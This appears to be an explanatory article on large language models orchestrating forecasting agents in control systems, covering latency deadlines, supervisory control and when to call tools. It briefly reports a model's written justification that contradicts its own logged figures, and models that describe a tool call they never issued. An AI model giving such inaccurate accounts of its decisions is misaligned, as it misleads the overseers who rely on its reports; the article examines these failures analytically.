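# Using a large language model to direct predictive agents in safety-relevant control, and checking its justifications

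## What it means for a language model to direct predictive agents

A control system repeatedly measures a physical process, works out its state, and acts on it. A thermostat does this using only the temperature. In some newer systems, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, directs several narrow algorithms that each forecast or compute one quantity. The language model selects which algorithms to run, combines their results into a decision, and explains that decision in writing. Anyone approving such a system must judge a component whose output can vary between runs and whose explanations read well even when they are wrong.

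### Control loops and tool calls

*Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* (Aghaee and Shaker, 2026), a review of 118 publications, describes the control loop as a chain. Sensors measure the process, and an estimation step infers its state from their raw readings. A planning or supervisory layer decides what to do, a controller turns that decision into commands, and actuators carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. The control cycle is the fixed interval within which the system must read its sensors and decide its next action.

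Most real systems have several layers of control loops. Fast controllers in the bottom layer hold a speed or a voltage steady, and they need exact timing and mathematical guarantees. Supervisory layers above them run more slowly, switching modes and handling alarms. Aghaee and Shaker find language models most credible in the upper layers, as aids to interpretation, diagnosis and supervision. They rate direct participation in control as the least mature and riskiest use.

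A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot read a radar or throw a switch on its own, but it can request such actions through a tool call. In *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026) explain how this works in an assistant they built for a mine's control room. The model writes a block of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software reads the block, runs the matching program, and adds the result to the model's input text as another structured block.

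*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) gives a small example involving an in-car assistant. A policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The model calls a tool to get the window positions, which are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open. It must then make two more calls, one to close each of the first two windows.

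A predictive agent is a program that forecasts or computes one quantity, such as the chance that a lorry will block a radio path in the next second. Despite the name, many are small neural networks or a few lines of arithmetic that cannot process language. The orchestrator is the language model that decides which agents to call and combines their outputs. Delegation means passing a question to a predictive agent instead of letting the language model answer it.

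### Why the forecasting goes to other algorithms

Language models' reputation as poor numerical predictors is partly deserved. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables of labelled examples in one prompt, without tools, and had it classify new rows. They then projected the same data onto more or fewer columns while roughly preserving its information. Of nine methods, the language model was the only one whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. It could still find and copy one designated column among 60, so its difficulty was in combining the numbers rather than reading them.

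Language models can do arithmetic, but slowly. The models in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) did badly at multiplication and division unless they first reasoned at length, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens take 50 seconds.

Newer results are mixed on whether general-purpose language models forecast better than specialised models. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 forecasting tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task is to predict how a quantity responds when someone changes the conditions that drive it. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on a forecast that repeats the last value by 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 70%, compared with 61 to 65% for the best specialised forecasting models.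 Every model did much worse when the new conditions lay outside the range in the history. In *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026), however, models built for numerical series took the top six places, and the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma models, which wrote their forecasts as text, did worse than a trivial baseline.

Language models can now forecast, so the better case for delegation is practical. Specialised forecasters are far smaller than frontier language models (Xu et al., 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*), which makes them easier to run on a roadside computer. Delegation also makes errors easier to trace. In *ChronoScribe* (2026), the language model writes only a typed instruction and a specialist model makes the forecast, so an engineer who finds a bad number knows which component produced it.

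The language model's strength is that it can use many kinds of input together, such as an alarm log, a maintenance note, an operator's request and a sensor warning, even if no programmer planned for that combination. The extra material helps only if it adds new information. According to *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026), text improves a forecast most when it contains information missing from the numerical data, such as a coming event. A notice that a road will close at noon would add such information, but a sentence restating the last five sensor readings would not.

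### Keeping a radio link to a moving vehicle

*ENWAR 3.0* (Nazar, Celik and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labour to a roadside radio station. The station communicates with passing vehicles over millimetre waves, which carry a lot of data but travel in narrow beams that a bus can block. It has a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that produces a 3D point cloud), and it also uses the vehicle's GPS position. The system has to choose a beam, predict blockages, and hand the vehicle over to a second station within range when the first can no longer serve it well.

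The beam comes from a fixed list of 64. The best beam maximises the received power |fᵢᴴh|², where h describes the radio channel to the vehicle and fᵢ the antenna settings for beam i. Trying all 64 takes too long in fast-changing surroundings, so a neural network predicts the best one from the last five sets of sensor readings. It has to look ahead because a car can cross an entire beam within one control cycle. At a distance of 20 metres, a 5.1° beam is about 1.8 metres across, and a car crossing it at 50 km/h covers about 4.2 metres in a 300-millisecond cycle.

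A second network estimates the probability of a blockage at each of the next five steps, up to 1.5 seconds ahead. These networks handle data far wider than the tables that the language model failed on in Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests. One processed radar frame holds 8 × 256 × 64 = 131,072 values.

The handover agent is simpler. Let P₁ and P₂ be the estimated received powers from the first and second stations. The agent recommends a switch if P₂ exceeds P₁ by a set margin, or if the blockage agent predicts a blockage on the first link and P₂ exceeds P₁ by any amount. Either condition must hold for at least five consecutive steps. This rule does not need a language model, which matters when judging how much the orchestrator contributes.

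### One decision, from sensors to written report

Nazar and colleagues print one case in full, taken from an offline preparation they call priming. During priming, people score the language model's answers and revise the prompt until the answers are good enough, without changing the model's weights.

The vehicle is at a busy junction with a stop sign. A sensor-health classifier, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, checks each sensor. It raises a degradation flag, which marks a sensor as currently unreliable, when more than 30% of that sensor's signal is impaired over five steps. The radar is at 42.1%, so the classifier flags it. The other sensors average 25.9% and stay in use.

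The flags go to a model-selection policy, a small neural network that learned by trial and error which versions of the agents to run. The beam agent and the blockage agent each have 15 versions, one for every combination of the four sensors (2⁴ − 1 = 15), which makes 225 pairs. The policy's training rewarded accuracy much more than speed. (The printed formula subtracts the blockage agent's delay from the beam agent's, which would reward a slow blockage agent; presumably the two delays should be added.) Its input in training was four yes-or-no flags, so an engineer could list all 16 possible situations beside the pair the policy selects for each. Here it selects camera, GPS and LiDAR for the beam and the camera alone for blockage.

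The language model receives the flags, the policy's selection and a memory of earlier faults and blockages, and issues a structured request to the agents. In one example, the blockage agent returns a probability of 0.9835, and the blockage has already lasted more than 1.5 seconds. The first station's best beam is number 40, with a power of 0.1226 on the dataset's scale. Beam 38 from the second station has a power of 0.1493, about 22% more. Because the blockage condition holds and the second station is stronger, the system hands the vehicle over to it on beam 38. The example also gives the first station's power as 0.1267, which would reduce the advantage to 18%. The action would be the same, because any advantage is enough under a blockage.

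The language model outputs a structured decision with fixed fields that software can read and check. The fields contain the action, the inputs used, the agents' results and the justification, meaning the reasons the model states. In ENWAR 3.0, the model writes the full report later. This takes two to three seconds, so Nazar and colleagues keep it out of the control path, the steps that must finish before the action takes effect.

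### What the tests covered and what is at stake

Nazar and colleagues worked from recorded data rather than on a live road. They took 18,667 samples from DeepSense6G, a public collection of synchronised sensor recordings. Something blocked the link in 3,617 of those samples, about 19%. The recordings held too little bad weather and too few broken sensors, so the researchers simulated faults by blurring and darkening camera frames, thinning out LiDAR points, and adding noise to the radar and jitter to the GPS. They computed the received powers behind each handover from a standard model of how radio signals weaken in city streets.

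Replaying recordings is less of a problem here than in a test of a self-driving car. Drivers do not brake in response to the roadside station changing beams, so the recorded traffic stays realistic whatever the system does. It is still unknown whether real faults look like the synthetic ones, and whether a real second station would have delivered the computed power.

If ENWAR 3.0 picks a bad beam or hands over too late, the vehicle's connection weakens or drops. How much this matters depends on how much the vehicle relies on the connection, for example to learn about traffic beyond the view of its own sensors. ENWAR 3.0 does not steer, brake or warn anyone.

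Other systems give a language model a similar role, but different things are at risk. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software in which a language model plans experiments at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, and writes the scripts that run them. A person must approve every step that controls the machine. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that several accelerators now use the software. The in-car assistant of Bouchekir and colleagues proposes actions on windows, climate and navigation, and conventional code checks each proposal before the action is carried out. In the mine control room, the orchestrator of Guerin and colleagues answers dispatchers' questions about lost production. So far it has only been tested on site, without a controlled evaluation.

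### Three questions to ask of any such system

A beam choice can be checked against the recording, which shows which beam received the most power. ENWAR 3.0's best result, 88.5%, is the share of cases in which that beam was among the agent's top three candidates. This is an easier target than naming the best beam outright. The average loss from imperfect choices in that configuration was small, at 0.009 decibels, or about 0.2% of the received power. An evaluation should consider both figures, because the first reflects how often the agent misses the best beam and the second measures how much power is lost as a result.

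A language model that directs predictive agents must answer in time for its answer to be useful. The mine's orchestrator took 70 to 130 seconds per answer in its site test, which is fast enough for a dispatcher reviewing last week's output. In ENWAR 3.0, that delay would span hundreds of control cycles, and even a correctly chosen beam would miss because the vehicle would have moved. Nazar and colleagues report a worst case of 289.7 milliseconds for ENWAR 3.0, within the 300 milliseconds available.

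The handover example shows that a model's stated reasons can be wrong even when its action is fine. The model's written report justifies beam 38 partly by its better alignment with the vehicle, but by the report's own figures, the centre of beam 38 is 2.06° from the vehicle's bearing and the centre of beam 40 is only 1.03° from it. That bearing is also taken from the first station, so it is of little use for judging a beam from the second. The human scorers still gave the report 9.1 out of 10.

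That is a failure of record consistency, the agreement of a justification with the logged sensor states, the agents' outputs and the action taken. A careful reader with the log can catch it. It is harder to establish faithfulness, which means that the stated reasons are the ones that actually influenced the decision, because a justification can match every entry in the log and still be unrelated to the choice. Garnelo and Czarnecki found a visible case of this problem, in which their model sometimes stated a rule for classifying the rows and then gave answers that did not follow it.

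## Setting the language model's authority and its deadline

The first design choice is which settings the language model may change and which stay with a fast conventional controller. This choice largely determines the model's deadline. A model that adjusts a production target every five minutes can take a minute to answer, but one that must respond before every beam change has a fraction of a second.

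### What the model may set

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) sorts published systems by how close the language model is to the actuators. In the most distant role, the model drafts controller code, which engineers verify before installing it. In a running system, the model can interpret logs and requests for the controller. It can also supervise by setting targets, limits or operating modes for a controller that keeps running on its own. Closer still, it can plan a sequence of steps or send commands to the motors itself. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the actuators. Engineers can prove that a conventional controller is stable, but existing methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to large language models.

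Many builders keep the language model out of direct, time-critical control. Dang and Gao (2026), in *Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems*, tested an in-car system that picks from a fixed list of actions, such as warning a tired driver or finding a charging station, and cannot steer or brake. In *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026), a model chooses which of four handlers to activate in the core of a 5G test network. It takes a median of 2.97 seconds per call, so it makes only the slower reconfiguration decisions. Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, handles the fast paths.

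A sound low-level controller does not protect a process from bad targets. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, measured this on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, a language model chose purity targets for both products, and a conventional controller carried them out. Compared with the same type of controller working without the model, this setup cut the accumulated error to about a third when the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, but made the error about ten times larger when the column had to hold its purity steady against disturbances.

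The model never touched the actuators, so it did this harm only through the targets it set. It abandoned the required purity in six runs in ten, and a one-line change to the prompt reduced this to none. The results come from one simulated column and mainly one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although a second model also handled disturbances badly. The results support letting the model set the targets when the operation has to change, and locking them when the operation only has to stay steady.

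### A slow model above a fast controller

Du and Chan describe the supervisory arrangement mathematically. In simplified form, the fast controller computes u(t) = κ(x(t); θ), where x is the state of the process, u is the command to the actuators, and θ stands for the settings the language model supplies. The controller runs at millisecond rates. The language model updates θ every few seconds or minutes, and θ stays constant in between.

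Engineers can then reuse methods developed for control over unreliable networks. The model's latency acts like a network delay. A failed call acts like a lost packet, because no update arrives and the controller keeps the old θ. A plausible but wrong answer acts like a disturbance, because the controller accepts and follows it.

For example, suppose the ideal target temperature drifts by 0.01 °C a second, and the model supplies a new target once a minute after three seconds of computing. Just before an update, the current target is based on data 63 seconds old, so it is off by up to 0.63 °C. If one call fails, the data are 123 seconds old by the next update and the error reaches 1.23 °C. The model is therefore suited only to settings whose correct value changes little over the update interval plus the model's latency.

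Wrong answers add to this error. Let the model's setting be θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, its command is off by at most L|δ|, where L is the most the command can change per unit change in the setting. Suppose a deviation x follows dx/dt = −0.2x + w, where w is the error in the command. If L = 0.1 and |δ| is at most 3, w stays within 0.3 of zero, and x settles within 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 units of zero. If |δ| could reach 30, the limit would be 15 units.

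Du and Chan's stability condition has two parts:

- With ideal settings, the fast loop must be input-to-state stable. This means that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation, which dies away once the disturbance stops.
- The model's error must be bounded in probability. For any size of error, there must be a known ceiling on how often the model exceeds it.

If both hold, the system should stay within a limit that grows with the model's error and with the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the conditions have to be established separately for each system.

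The second condition is harder to meet. Du and Chan acknowledge that the bound is generally unavailable, because a language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities do not reveal its error rate. The mathematics also requires errors to have a measurable size, such as a target that is 3 degrees off, but a wrong choice among agents or operating modes has no comparable measure. Du and Chan note that researchers have barely analysed stability when a language model switches modes.

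Engineers can impose their own limits on numerical settings. If software restricts a target to between 60 and 70 degrees, and the ideal value lies in that range, the model's target can't be more than 10 degrees off. Rosenthal's system also limits how fast the targets can change.

### ENWAR 3.0's 300 milliseconds

ENWAR 3.0 does not follow this two-speed pattern. Its language model has little authority, since a small learned policy selects the agent versions and a fixed rule recommends handovers. Yet in every 300-millisecond cycle, the language model must issue its request before the beam agent can run. Nazar and colleagues report a worst case of 222.7 ms for this step, using a 3-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre graphics processor. The slowest beam agent adds 66.98 ms, for a total of 289.7 ms, which leaves about 10 ms to spare.

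The blockage agent takes up to 59.47 ms but adds nothing to the total because it runs at the same time as the beam agent. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the general rule that the time to an answer is the duration of the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. Speeding up a step outside that chain saves no time.

Nazar and colleagues print the total only for the 3B model. The same addition for the larger models puts all of them over 300 ms:

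| Model | Agent call (ms) | Plus slowest beam agent (ms) | Total without the four-sensor beam agent (ms) | Written report (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 222.7 | 289.7 | 284.2 | 2.17 |
| 8B | 235.1 | 302.1 | 296.6 | 2.23 |
| 32B | 241.2 | 308.2 | 302.7 | 2.45 |
| 70B | 242.6 | 309.6 | 304.1 | 3.08 |
| 3B, unprimed | 618.8 | 685.8 | 680.3 | 2.90 |

The 8B model misses the deadline by only 2 ms, and would meet it if the slowest beam agent, the version that uses all four sensors, were removed. The slowest remaining beam agent takes 61.48 ms. The four-sensor version is also less accurate than two of the faster versions. Its top-three accuracy is 85.8%, against 88.5% for the version that uses camera, GPS and LiDAR.

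Priming affects response time far more than model size does. The unprimed 3B model, which works from a prompt template, needs more than two cycles for the agent call alone. Priming doesn't change the weights, so the time saved presumably comes from a shorter or cached prompt.

"Worst case" here appears to mean the longest time measured, not a proven limit. A model call 5% slower than that recorded maximum would miss the deadline. The agents' timings are for one sample at a time on a processor in steady operation. They don't list the time to load an agent into memory separately, although the system activates agents as needed. Model size also has a surprisingly small effect. A 70B model has 23 times as many parameters as a 3B model and would normally take much longer to produce each token, yet its agent call takes only 9% longer. A builder should repeat these measurements on the hardware that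 will run the system.

The sum also leaves out some steps that seem to depend on one another. Nazar and colleagues run the sensor-health classifier (3 ms) and the selection policy (2 ms) while the language model prepares its request, even though the request relies on their results. Run in order, with the 3 ms handover agent at the end, these steps would bring the chain to 297.7 ms. Nazar and colleagues also describe sending the handover result back to the language model for a final decision. Unless the language model's 222.7 ms already includes that decision, a second call of the same length would bring the total to about 520 ms.

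A two-speed version would avoid the problem by having the language model review the choice of agent versions in the background. The beam agent has to run every cycle because the best beam can change within one. The choice of versions depends on sensor flags that the classifier bases on five cycles of data, and it can safely stay constant for a while. The classifier, the policy, the slowest beam agent and the handover agent take about 75 ms in sequence, a quarter of the cycle. Even the 70B model would be fast enough for the background review.

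### The explanation arrives after the action

ENWAR 3.0 produces a written report outside the control path. With the 3B model, the report takes 2.17 seconds, or about seven cycles. A car at 50 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

Because of this delay, a model that writes one report at a time can explain only about one decision in seven. Writing several at once would increase the load on the processor, which could slow the control path's calls if they run on the same processor. The system also updates its memory of earlier faults and blockages in this background process, so that memory can be several cycles out of date. A late report cannot prevent a bad action, and its faithfulness needs a separate test.

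Some information changes slowly enough that a much longer delay is acceptable. ENWAR 3.0 uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to describe the weather and the type of scene from a camera frame. This takes 2.34 seconds per frame, but the system does it only occasionally, for example once an hour.

### Why the slowest calls matter most

Dang and Gao's in-car system depends on a cloud model, Alibaba's qwen-plus. Over 450 test inputs, its median latency was 2.1 seconds and its 95th percentile was 8.9 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 58 metres in the median time and 246 metres in 8.9 seconds. A delay of 8.9 seconds hardly matters for finding a charging station, but it is long for a warning to a tired driver. In later tests, the median and 95th percentile were 2.0 and 10.9 seconds over 90 repeat runs, and 2.5 and 10.3 seconds over 30 runs with vehicle hardware attached.

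The median decision time is a poor measure of safety, because half of all decisions take longer and any of them may be urgent. A system with a 300 ms cycle makes 12,000 decisions an hour. If 99% of them are on time, 120 an hour are late. To be late less than once an hour on average, the system must meet its deadline in more than 99.99% of cycles. A 95th percentile is therefore too coarse for such a system, although it may be enough for an assistant that makes a few suggestions per journey.

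Means can also mislead. In Dang and Gao's comparison system, one stalled run raised the mean run time from 2.7 to 24.9 seconds but left the median at 2.1 seconds. Over 450 runs, that increase implies the stalled run lasted about 2.8 hours. Dang and Gao attribute it to a scheduling or infrastructure fault, and their 30-second timeout evidently did not end it. A deadline therefore needs a timer that runs separately from the process waiting for the model and starts a fallback (a simple predefined behaviour) when time runs out.

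A decision is also more likely to be late when it needs several calls. If each call has a 5% chance of being late and the decision waits for three independent calls, the chance of a late decision is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The longest chain also grows. On school-level mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues measured an average of 5.4 seconds for a single model call and 32 to 81 seconds for three existing multi-agent systems. Their own method took 11.7 seconds and was about as accurate as those systems. During training, it penalises steps according to how close they are to the longest chain. When it runs, it can cancel the remaining agents if the answers so far agree. Even 11.7 seconds is far too slow for choosing a beam, though it would be fast enough for a distillation column.

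### Designs that limit the model's time

Each token takes time to generate, so a builder can shorten a call by limiting the number of tokens the model generates. *GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated spacecraft that must approach one craft while avoiding another that guards it. In each control cycle, a small language model first reasons about its next move within a fixed token limit. A second call turns the intended move into a structured thrust command, with no further free text. A larger model does the longer reasoning offline, analyzing recorded flights and revising a playbook of rules for the small model's prompt.

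The results depended on how the guard behaved. Against a guard that blocked the way, GUIDE scored about 51,000 (lower is better), compared with 478,000 for a standard optimal controller and 29 million for a simple rule for flying towards the target. Against a guard that chased the spacecraft, the simple rule beat GUIDE, scoring 37,000 to its 72,000. Revising the playbook could also make scores much worse. In the blocking scenario, the version after the best one scored 7.9 million, so engineers should test each revision and freeze the one they approve. Carrasco and colleagues don't report response times, so it is unclear how tight a deadline the design could meet.

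Dividing a token limit by the generation speed gives a time estimate. In one of Rosenthal's configurations, the model may write up to 512 tokens in its first answer and up to 4,096 in each of up to two revisions. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that is at most 5 + 41 + 41 = 87 seconds, well within the five-minute cycle. At the same speed, writing 30 tokens would take up an entire 300 ms cycle.

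Such estimates exclude network delays and waiting time at the provider, and they assume that the provider applies the requested settings. The service that hosted Rosenthal's main model kept generating reasoning text even though the request had switched it off. A limit can also cut off a structured answer partway, so the receiving software must be able to reject incomplete answers.

Another option is to limit the number of steps the model can take. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms that has a fixed step limit. Software checks each proposed action against a list of permitted ones before running it. The step limit stops the model from looping indefinitely, but a single step can still stall, so this design also needs a timer.

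Fixed rules can also do the orchestrator's job. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, give each feedback loop in a dairy barn's ventilation system its own language-model agent. They tested two orchestrators above these agents, a deterministic chain of rules and a version of Claude that runs at a slower pace. The rules use selectors, a standard device in process control. For example, if the temperature loop's output is 60% fan speed and the humidity loop's is 80%, a MAX selector picks 80%. The rules take almost no time to run and always give the same result for the same inputs.

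Nogueira and Skogestad report that the orchestrator resolves every conflict between constraints deterministically, whatever the language models output. With Claude as orchestrator, that can be true only if fixed rules make the final decision. The loop agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, offline on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With one decision every five minutes, the four-day test scenario has 1,152 decision times, and the agents produced a written rationale alongside the control record. This shows that cheap local hardware is enough for a slow process, but not how a small model would perform with a deadline of a few hundred milliseconds.

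### Letting the model act in the fast loop

Some researchers put the model directly into the fast loop. RT-2, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements in under a second. Du and Chan accept that limiting the language model to a supervisory role reflects what engineers can currently prove, not a fundamental limit.

A vision-language-action model can respond to anything it sees and draw on knowledge from internet-scale training data, whereas a supervisor can adjust only the settings that designers have exposed. This advantage helps most in tasks for which no good conventional controller exists. But these models are specially trained to output actions, so their speed does not show that a general-purpose language model could orchestrate other agents as quickly.

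General-purpose models have also controlled processes directly. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), prompting alone was enough for workable control. Versions with tools adapted better to changing objectives but could be more sensitive to constraints. The physical experiments in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) used cloud-hosted models and laboratory equipment with slow dynamics. A delay of a few seconds does little harm if a process takes many minutes to respond. These results do not carry over to choosing a beam, because the effect of latency depends on the speed of the process.

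Du and Chan name three requirements for moving a language model closer to the actuators. The model must be fast enough, a certified safety filter must be able to overrule it, and its error must have a known bound. Smaller models are making the speed requirement easier to meet. A model that acts as a supervisor also lacks a known error bound, but its mistakes pass through a stable controller, and its slower pace leaves more time to check them.

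ENWAR 3.0 would gain little from letting its language model take direct control. The beam agent already runs in the fast loop and, like the language model, is a neural network without a stability proof. It takes less than a third of the time the language model needs just to issue its request.

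## Deciding when to answer directly and when to call an agent

Calling an agent often gives a better answer than the orchestrator's own, but it takes longer, and the agent can be wrong too. A builder can choose between calling an agent and answering directly by comparing the expected loss of each option.

### The delegation rule

Suppose the orchestrator must settle whether a bus is about to block the radio link. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, d the chance that a direct answer is wrong, and a the chance that the answer is still wrong after a call. With probability q, the call misses the deadline and the system uses its fallback, keeping the current beam, at an expected loss F. Even a punctual call has a small price c, because the vehicle moves while the agent computes. If a direct answer would arrive on time, the orchestrator should call when

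(1 − q)aL + qF + c < dL.

Take L = 100, d = 0.20, a = 0.04, F = 40 and c = 1. These values are invented, but the timings are ENWAR 3.0's worst cases, 223 ms for the smallest model's request and 59 ms for the blockage agent. Assume that writing a direct answer takes as long as writing a request. The expected losses are then:

| Deadline | Model answers directly (223 ms) | Model calls the agent (282 ms) | Software calls the agent (59 ms) |
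|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 250 ms | 20 | 41 | 5 |
| 200 ms | 40 | 41 | 5 |

With 300 ms available, the model should call the agent. With 250 ms, the call always finishes too late, so the model should answer directly, even though the road and the agent are the same. In practice, call times vary. If q is the chance of missing the deadline, the expected loss from calling is 5 + 36q, and calling is better than answering directly as long as q is below about 42%.

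The last column is best or tied for best at every deadline. If the agent beats the language model on every question of a given type, ordinary software can call the agent without consulting the model. Asking the model to choose is useful only when the right choice varies from case to case.

The value of a call must reflect the quality of the final answer, including any mistake the model makes in using the agent's result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested this with a calculator on arithmetic word problems with large numbers. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02. When a cap limited its calls to 20% of the problems, it scored 0.14. The calculator was accurate, but the model often failed to make use of it.

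Wu and colleagues distinguish a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility. A model needs a tool when its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard. The tool's utility is the answer's score with the tool minus its score without it. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, places and other entities with and without a web search. Searching improved 44% of the 350 answers that were weak without it, and worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good.

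Stronger models also choose badly when to search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on this task without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better option for each question with hindsight would have scored 0.94 while searching on only 39% of the questions. No real policy could close that gap completely, because part of it is luck: taking the better of two variable answers raises the average even if the tool is useless.

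### Fixed rules and tables of past results

ENWAR 3.0, by Nazar and colleagues, uses a fixed rule based on task type. It sends any task that requires explicit algorithmic processing, such as beam prediction or handover evaluation, to an agent and lets the language model reason about the rest. An engineer can check the rule by reading it, but it treats all cases of a type alike.

A table of past results makes the rule more precise. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) divide the inputs into regions, such as subjects in an exam, and estimate how often each agent is right in each region. Each estimate starts from a few imaginary results, so that a short record does not produce extreme values. For example, if an agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then gets 18 of 20 cases right, the estimate is 19/22, or 86%. The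 system updates the table as results arrive. Before choosing an agent, it excludes any that are unavailable or too slow.

To choose among the remaining agents, Bhatt and colleagues multiply an agent's accuracy in the current region by its overall accuracy, then divide by its cost. Dividing by cost is risky where errors are dangerous, because it can favor a less accurate agent however much harm its errors do. For example, if each agent is as accurate in the region as it is overall, one that is right 60% of the time at a cost of 1 scores 0.36, while one that is right 95% of the time at a cost of 3 scores only 0.30. The delegation rule avoids this by putting errors and costs in the same units and adding them.

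Bhatt and colleagues also show that orchestration helps only if agents differ in accuracy or cost. They divide the best achievable accuracy by the accuracy of choosing an agent at random. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time by day and 60% by night, and a second is right 60% by day and 90% by night. With equal numbers of day and night cases, perfect selection gives 90% and random selection 75%, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio is also 1.2 if the first agent is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, day and night, but then the builder could always use the first. The best single agent is therefore a better baseline than random choice.

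*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (Sanabria, 2026) is a simulated Mars rover study in which the agents barely differ. Sanabria wrote a program that generated 100 scenarios, and in each the system had to proceed, pause, reroute or request human review. One design gave the full scenario to a single model. The other gave parts of it to four specialists, for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning, and an orchestrator combined their reports. Each design ran five times per scenario.

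| Model and design | Correct action | Mean time (s) | Mean tokens | Spurious hazards per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single | 81.0% | 2.32 | 458 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 73.4% | 11.83 | 2,273 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5.5, single | 97.4% | 6.06 | 548 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5, multi-agent | 93.4% | 35.59 | 3,160 | 2.51 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but those in time and tokens were clear. The specialists were the same model with different prompts, and they had no tools and no information that the single model lacked. The result is a good reason not to split a language model into roles when one prompt can hold all the facts. It is weak evidence about calling a blockage network that processes raw camera frames, which the orchestrator cannot do. The scenarios and their correct answers were also synthetic, so the accuracies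 do not apply to real rovers.

### Leaving the choice to a prompted model

The easiest method to build is to describe the agents in the prompt and let the model decide whether to call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark for this decision. Its 18 environments test whether a model can judge its own arithmetic, knowledge, and ability to follow a long procedure without making mistakes. Each environment has easy tasks that most models can do unaided, hard tasks that almost none can, and medium tasks.

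The six open models tested called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" removed only 0.06 calls per task on average. Telling them that tools were expensive removed 0.46 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, because the models also skipped calls they needed.

Asking a model to reason first about whether to call an agent did not reliably help. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described the call it was going to make but never issued a valid one. A control system needs to check for this failure, since the text reads as if the agent had run.

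Other models call too rarely. Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Latent Control*, gave several models trivia questions and the option of a web search. Qwen3-VL-32B searched only 22 times and failed to search 328 times when it needed to. A builder therefore can't assume that all models err in the same direction, and a prompt written to restrain one model may do harm when used with another.

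### Reading the model's internal states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before producing each token. These can contain information that does not appear in the model's text. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to predict from the hidden states whether a task needed a tool. To get the labels, they had the model answer 900 training tasks without tools and recorded which ones it got wrong.

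The classifier reads the hidden states before the model writes its first token, and adds less than a millisecond. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random case that needs a tool above a random case that does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Software then starts the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needs a tool. This removed 0.48 calls per task, about as many as the warning about expense did, but accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 8.4.

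The main results use a threshold of 0.5, so the model answers directly if the estimated chance of needing a tool is below one half. A safety-relevant system will often need a much lower threshold. With the numbers from the worked example, a punctual call has an expected loss of 5 and a wrong direct answer costs 100, so the orchestrator should call whenever the chance of a wrong direct answer exceeds 5%. At a 40% chance, a threshold of 0.5 would accept an expected loss of 40 to avoid one of 5. The estimates must also be calibrated for this to work, meaning that cases rated 5% do fail about 5% of the time. A high AUROC does not guarantee that. (The description of the method also states the threshold's effect backwards. Under the printed rule, lowering the threshold produces more calls.)

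Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers and found that need was much easier to predict than utility, because utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. With their need classifier, Mistral 3.1 24B used the calculator on 43% of the arithmetic problems instead of 5%, and the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

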